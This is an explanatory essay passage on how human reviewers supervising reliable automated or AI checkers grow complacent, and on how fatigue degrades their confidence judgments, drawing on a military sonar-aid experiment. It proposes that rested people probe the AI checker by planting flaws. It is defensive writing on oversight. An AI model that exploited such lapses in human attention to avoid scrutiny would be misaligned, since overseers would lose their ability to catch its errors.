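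Reliable automated checkers can make people careless. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, describes complacency as monitoring an automated system too little, so that its failures have worse consequences. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and is more likely when a system is highly reliable and doesn't explain itself. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that people supervising systems that almost never fail tend to underestimate the chance of failure. As AI checkers improve, even well-rested reviewers may pay less attention to them.

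It is less clear whether fatigue makes this worse. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, a review of bias in medical AI, says it does, but the tired students in the Berlin experiment checked their automated aid more carefully.

A military experiment suggests that fatigue can harm people's judgment about an automated aid's output even when their accuracy holds up. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 military personnel trained to find dangerous objects in sonar images of the sea floor. The participants did one session unaided while alert, then stayed awake for at least 24 hours and did three more with an aid that highlighted likely targets. The aid sometimes highlighted harmless objects or missed real targets.

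The operators' accuracy with the aid stayed stable as they grew more tired, but their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right. They also trusted the aid less, although it behaved the same way throughout. In real missions, commanders use these confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a misleading rating can matter even when the operator's average accuracy is good.

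Each session with the aid came later in the period awake than the last, so repeated exposure to its mistakes may have lowered trust as much as fatigue did. Nobody did the task without the aid while tired, so the experiment can't show that the aid protected accuracy. It also tested only one sleepless night rather than months of short sleep.

Still, the finding about confidence is a concern for a team that relies on AI checking. A reviewer who can't recheck every verdict will probably recheck the ones she feels least sure about, which may no longer be the ones most likely to be wrong.

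AI checking is therefore a better reason to let people sleep than to remove them from the work. The checker could do the overnight reading, and rested people could spend the day investigating what it flagged, planting new kinds of flaws to test the checker, and deciding which results still need a human reader. The team would have to repeat those tests whenever the checker or the models it checks changed, which might be every few weeks in a crunch.
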